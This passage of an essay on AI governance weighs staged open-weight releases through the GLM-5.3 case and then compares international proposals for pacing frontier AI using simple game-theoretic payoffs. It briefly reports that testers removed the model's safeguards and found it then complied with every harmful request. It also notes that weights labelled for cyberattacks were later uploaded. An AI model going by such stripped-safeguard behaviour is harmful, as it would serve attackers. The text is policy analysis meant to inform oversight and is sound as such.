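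Supporters of openness therefore ask how much a particular release adds to the existing risk. If a comparable model is already public, withholding another protects hardly anyone and deprives everyone else of its use. Open models also have considerable benefits. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task on the software engineering test, compared with $13.41 for Claude Fable 5. Papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal.

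People who favour staging can reply that this reasoning covers only one release at a time. Ten releases that each add a little to what is already public can together add a lot. They can accept the benefits of open release for nearly all models and still want to slow the release of the first one to reach a dangerous level of ability. In 2024, Bateman and colleagues knew of no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly shouldn't have. They called that judgement tentative, and models have become much more capable since.

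Z.ai tried a short version of staging on 14 August 2026, when it announced GLM-5.3 but withheld the weights. The model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards first. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Z.ai missed its announced date and published the weights on 28 August. By the company's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on a test of exploiting flaws, up from 24.4 for its predecessor.

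Z.ai also replaced the permissive MIT licence with its own, which the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face lists. Hosting companies are likely to respect a licence because the developer could sue them, but somebody planning a break-in is unlikely to. The change also did not affect the copies of GLM-5.2 that people already had. The hardware may have been a greater obstacle, since even a compressed GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has.

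The two weeks of work on safeguards probably achieved little against determined users. In September Anthropic tested the published model and found that it wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers removed its safeguards. A delay does more good if people use it to protect what the model might attack, for example by having the model find flaws in common software so the makers can fix them. Those fixes would still work after someone altered the model.

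That would take longer than two weeks, and supporters of openness reasonably ask who decides when a stage ends. Bateman and colleagues observed that a small number of companies had made most release decisions, largely in private and partly for commercial reasons. A company could keep a model closed for years by saying it was still in its first stage. That would be harder if the company had to publish an end date and give reasons for any extension.

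Z.ai could choose when to release the files, but after 28 August it could not control what people did with them. By early October, someone had uploaded the version labelled for cyberattacks.

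## International AI governance: which proposals survive the comparison

Most proposals for governing AI internationally apply before a model is released, when only a handful of companies have the most capable models and could agree to wait or be ordered to. Supporters call this pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), explains that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outside evaluators would confirm this. No government can order every developer in the world to do so, so a pacing agreement would depend, as a blockchain's rules do, on what the participants expect of one another.

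### When a promise is enough

Suppose two developers each choose whether to pace or race. Each gets a payoff of 4 if both pace, but only 2 if both race, because they cut corners and accidents follow. A developer who paces while the other races falls behind and gets nothing. The result depends on the payoff for racing while the other paces.

Suppose racing while the other developer paces is worth 3, perhaps because a rushed model is dangerous even to the winner. Pacing together is worth 4, so a developer would race only if it doubted that the other would pace. If it thinks the other will pace with probability *q*, pacing is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so it paces when *q* is above two thirds. A public promise that both developers trust can therefore be enough to get them both to pace. Blockchain users face the same coordination game over a fork.

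Now let racing alone pay 5. Racing is then better whatever the other developer does, and a promise is no help, because a developer who believes its rival's promise can gain 1 by breaking its own. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. For an agreement to hold, cheating has to cost more than it gains:

chance of detection × penalty > 1

The penalty must be more than 2 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and more than 10 if they catch one in ten.

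Even then, the developers need some trust. Suppose the expected penalty, meaning the chance of detection times the penalty, is 1.5. A developer whose rival paces now gets 3.5 from racing, which is less than the 4 it gets from pacing. But if it expects its rival to race, it will race as well, because racing then gets it 0.5 and pacing gets it 0. Each developer therefore paces only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to pace. The penalty has turned the dilemma into a coordination game, in which public promises are useful again. Pacing is the better choice regardless of what the rival does only when the expected penalty is above 2.

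Developers who face each other repeatedly might keep an agreement not to race without an outside penalty, because each can punish a cheat by racing in the next round. The cheat gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later round. This works only if the rival notices in time and there is a later round. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. If a few months of such progress gave one developer a lead that nobody could close, its rivals would have no way to punish it.

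### Which game the developers are in

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, the harder of these games. That July, employees of the leading AI companies wrote in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, doesn't expect promises to be enough, because "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk (quoted in Stanton, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

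David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, took the opposite view in September. He argued that companies that want to slow down don't need the government's permission, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

Sacks and Amodei can both point to what the companies did in 2026. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in at Hugging Face forced his company to pause its own training. Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on future ones. No law required any of this, so a company can slow down on its own. But Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), and Anthropic has not imposed that on itself. A leading company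 can probably absorb a delay of a few weeks but not one of several months, in which case Sacks would be right about short delays and Amodei about long ones.

Amodei also thinks a company can change its rivals' payoffs by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the responsible practice that made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want the job. A more serious objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to count, which pushes its rivals to race too. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence (AI far more capable than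 people).

Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of the danger. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if it ends in disaster. At a 50% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 5, and the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 70% it is worth 3, and they are in a coordination game. The change comes at 60%. So someone who expects a disaster can hope that rivals will slow down once they understand the danger, whereas someone who thinks careful work can remove most of the danger thinks winning is worth cheating for. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". A developer who believed this of its own models, but not of its rival's, would have the strongest reason to race.

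### What each proposal would do

The main proposals differ most in whether anyone could force a developer to stop.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who can act in an emergency | How others check | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Left open | Nobody yet | With tools that nobody has built yet | It has no obligations to leave |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Each company | Each company | Audits and board oversight | It stops complying |
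| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Congress and an agency | The government, by blocking a release or a training run | Licensed testers, and evaluators inside each company | It gives up frontier AI or moves abroad |
| Treaty to halt superintelligence | Member states | Member states | By tracking AI chips and their use | It withdraws and risks retaliation |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | A board of member states | The board, through the UN Security Council | Inspections | It gives notice |
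| UN panel and dialogue | Each government for itself | Nobody | No checks | It stops taking part |

More than 1,200 employees, including some senior executives, signed "Pacing the Frontier" within a day or so of its publication (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown in case the world needed one, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. OpenAI endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz argues that without this groundwork, it will be too late to coordinate, or people will have to do it by much worse means. AFRINIC's history supports this argument, because the registry had no procedure for appointing temporary directors when its board lapsed and could not agree on one during a lawsuit. But the letter does not specify who would decide to use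 the tools, and most of the disputes in Bitcoin and Ethereum began over that kind of question.

Two months later, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that broke the accord would risk little more than embarrassment. A promise made alongside the president might still be enough if the developers are in a coordination game, but if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, it won't hold once keeping it becomes a serious disadvantage.

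Amodei's November plan would add a penalty by letting the government block a model's release and even an internal training run. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or started using one internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control. Detection would become more likely because evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" would work inside each company, much as supervisors work inside banks.

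Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thinks this comes close to a licence to train. In September, Parekh notes, Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research. Amodei would now rather an agency blocked models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards. A limit on computing power slows careful and careless companies alike, whereas under Amodei's thresholds a company could go faster by making its models safer. But an agency can count chips more reliably than it can measure a model's abilities.

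American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei would hold them back by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off their remote access to data centres and cracking down on distillation. These restrictions might protect the American lead while American companies wait, but Chinese officials have no reason to regard them as China's part of an agreement. They could also make it harder to coordinate with China on safety, which was the last step in Amodei's September plan. He welcomes one modest start, a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

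The waiting period would use up some of that lead. Mozilla estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and 60 to 90 days is a large part of that. Many of the best open models are Chinese. The setback would be smaller than it looks, though, because a company could sell its new model and continue research with older ones during the wait.

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published their own. They called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with companies raising those limits only as they proved that their safeguards work. According to Parekh, they named no role for government and no means of enforcement. When two rivals both ask for limits, each has more reason to expect the other to comply, but either can still cheat.

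Some researchers go much further and have drafted the full text of a treaty to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that capped the computing power used in any training run and tracked AI chips to enforce the cap. The researchers accept that the world would forgo useful AI, America would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and some governments might turn the controls against their own people. They think racing is riskier. Amodei calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that an authoritarian state would build the technology first.

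Chips are easier to track than software, because few companies make them and the largest training runs fill whole data centres. But the cap would have to fall over time as developers learned to get the same abilities from less computing. It also would not affect open models already released, which nobody can withdraw.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 signatures. But the proposal doesn't specify how to measure consensus or who would declare that the conditions had been met. The companies behind SegWit2x had the same problem in 2017, when they claimed the support of most of Bitcoin's mining power and then found that they lacked consent. The problem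 could be worse under a treaty, because a state would have a reason to leave if it thought the others would never agree to lift the ban.

### The trouble with copying the nuclear inspectors

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world might need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA sends inspectors to check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting nuclear material to make them. If its board of 35 governments finds that a country has broken the rules, the board can report it to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most of these inspections, and a country can leave the treaty with three months' notice.

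North Korea tested each part of this arrangement. In 1992 inspectors found that it had given an inconsistent account of its plutonium. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty, and a month later the board reported it to the Security Council. The council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. The inspectors had detected the cheating, but the penalty was too small and came too late. The system has worked much better elsewhere. Nearly every country has joined the treaty, and very few have tried to build a weapon in breach of it.

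An AI agency would have a harder job than the IAEA. The treaty lets the five established nuclear powers keep their weapons, and the IAEA concentrates on everybody else. The strongest AI developers are in the United States and China, so an AI agency would have to start with the states most able to refuse it. In the late 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to check each other's missiles with their own inspectors instead of the IAEA's. This seems a closer model for AI, and the incident hotline could be a first step towards it.

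In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies that cannot give orders: a scientific panel of 40 experts to publish yearly assessments of AI, and a Global Dialogue where governments and others discuss them. The panel could still affect the pacing game, because a developer's choice depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is and on what it thinks its rivals believe. A report that every government had read might change both beliefs. But companies have the best evidence about their own unreleased models, and they may keep it private, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in December 2026 with their methods for attacking cryptography.

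### Washington, the courts and the charge of capture

A treaty or an inspection agency would achieve little without the United States, whose government is against strong rules. Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had already said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence" in Washington.

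Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected a veto, which Congress can override only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now cooperate.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry would write rules to suit itself. Critics who want more regulation share part of this worry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

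Rules can favour large companies without mentioning them. Chris McElroy, a former building contractor who wrote an article for CircleID comparing internet and AI governance, gives an example from Philadelphia. The city received 60 million dollars of federal money to restore old houses and had to let any firm bid for the work. It then announced that it would pay contractors only after a year, which in practice excluded small firms. Audits and resident evaluators could also exclude a young AI company, since they would cost it a far larger share of its income than they would cost Anthropic.

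Still, several parts of Amodei's plan would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. He wants the government to be able to stop Anthropic's own training runs. He asks that a federal law be "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, so that states could pass stricter ones. He also says companies that comply with the law should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The greater danger is in who would run the tests. If only the companies' staff and former staff understood them, the agency would depend on the people it was supposed to check. This is why Cohen stresses the need for expertise that AI companies don't own. Sacks's objection also applies to the White House accord, which leaves the companies to police themselves.

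Competition law makes it harder for the companies to settle the matter without the government. In a September statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on pacing, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Later that month Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's first essay. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company SpaceXAI. They claimed that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

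The law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then get less for their money. The subscribers may well lose their suit, since praising a slowdown in public is different from agreeing on one. But even an unsuccessful suit could do damage. Public promises help in a coordination game because everyone can see them, including people looking for evidence of collusion. If a company's lawyers tell it to keep quiet for that reason, it can't reassure its rivals.

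This also weakens Sacks's argument that companies need no permission to slow down. One company can slow down alone without breaking competition law, but several that agree to do so may need legal protection. Amodei had acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Without that support, the developers could fail to slow down even if all of them wanted to.

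### What an AI body could borrow from ICANN

McElroy calls ICANN a failed attempt at a single global body for technical coordination and asks whether an "IAEA for AI" would repeat the mistake. ICANN is still a tempting model for AI because it coordinates a worldwide system without an army. But McElroy observes that ICANN manages a root that must be unique, whereas AI has no root, and he wonders whether this makes AI harder or easier to govern.

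Rules are harder to enforce on AI developers than on internet providers. A provider that ignores ICANN may cut off its own customers, but a developer that ignores an AI agency still has a working model. The agency would have to work through something developers can't do without. In a reply to McElroy's article, Mark Datysgeld suggests the supply of computing power, the large distribution platforms and the rules that companies must follow to do business. He doubts that these can stop people from using AI, because a home graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory can already run open models that do a wide range of legal and illegal work. Pacing AI development requires much less, since it only has to reach the few organisations that can train a frontier model.

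ICANN's narrow job also helped it refuse Ukraine's request. McElroy fears that AI bodies will drift from technical coordination into political disputes over content. An agency that dealt only with the largest training runs could turn away most requests like Ukraine's, but governments would bring it their complaints if it also decided what chatbots may say.

An agreement among AI developers is more likely to hold because there are few of them. Recalling open-weight models is harder because many people may already have copies by the time anyone wants to recall them. If six companies each have a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, independently, the chance that all six do is 0.95^6, or about 74%. With 60 companies, it would be below 5%. In 2013, Bitcoin's developers needed the cooperation of only two mining pools to move the network to one chain. But the pools' operators gained nothing by staying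 on the losing chain, whereas an AI company might gain a great deal by training in secret.

Secret training is also much harder to spot than a bad block on Bitcoin. AI developers have no shared record that everyone can check, so outsiders can't see what a company is training unless someone lets them into the building or tracks its chips. This makes evaluators inside the companies more important to a pacing agreement than a vote or a public pledge.

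### Could AI have an emergency council?

When Arbitrum's council signs a change, the network's nodes carry it out. An international AI council could sign an order to stop a training run, but somebody would still have to switch off the machines. Within a country, the government can enforce such an order, because its courts can fine a company or jail its executives and its police can enter a data centre. American developers would have to move their chips and staff abroad to carry on under the old rules, as the founders of Ethereum Classic did.

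No authority above states can enforce rules on them directly. An international council could order China to stop an AI training run, but it would depend on Chinese officials to enforce the order, or on other countries to punish a refusal. States can impose much larger penalties than the users of a blockchain can, including trade sanctions and, in extreme cases, military force. The threat of such penalties could strongly deter cheating, but an attack on a data centre over a mistaken suspicion could cause a worse disaster than the training run.

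An emergency power is therefore most realistic at the national level. Stopping a training run causes delay and costs money, but the company can resume it later, whereas nobody can take back weights after a release or a theft. This is a good reason to let an agency order a short halt on limited evidence but require a fuller hearing before the agency extends it. Arbitrum similarly divides the work between its council and its voters.

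Arbitrum's council had no published criteria for deciding which thefts justified a freeze. Amodei tries to avoid this problem by asking for "a well-defined administrative process", so that officials can't block models through arbitrary or secret decisions. Without one, a government could use safety as an excuse to punish a company it disliked. The company would find this hard to prove, because much of the evidence about a dangerous model would be secret for good reasons.

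### Leaving use to the people who know it

Alex Chalmers of the Cosmos Institute would rely on many overlapping institutions instead of one regulator. In an essay that Belshaw quotes at length in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Chalmers draws partly on Ostrom's work on shared resources to argue that "governance must go where the knowledge is". Professional bodies, universities and open-source communities would each govern how people use AI in their own field. A medical association, for example, knows more about the risks of automated diagnosis than a general AI agency would. Most of these bodies already exist, and a company would find it harder to capture all of them than a single regulator.

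Chalmers would still leave the security of frontier models and the thresholds for dangerous abilities to states. He also admits that "No quantity of nested enterprises can resolve the production-side concentration of frontier AI."

Readers commenting on the Cosmos Institute site raised two further problems. One pointed out that Ostrom's farmers and fishers wanted to preserve a resource they used, whereas taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars might call them unsafe to protect their jobs. Another doubted that professional bodies would stand up to the AI companies if they could lose referrals or face retaliation for refusing. The bodies would then pass the companies' wishes on to their members and present this as oversight. Both objections are fair, but they apply to some fields more than others. A hospital, for example, can usually buy from another supplier and has its own reasons to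 avoid a dangerous product.

These institutions could also help with pacing by making it less profitable to race. If hospitals, insurers and schools all refused to buy models from a company that skipped safety checks, the payoff from racing alone might fall from 5 to 3. That would deter a company that races in order to sell its models. It would do much less to deter a company that kept its best model to itself and used it to build the next one, because that company would have no customers to lose until it had finished.
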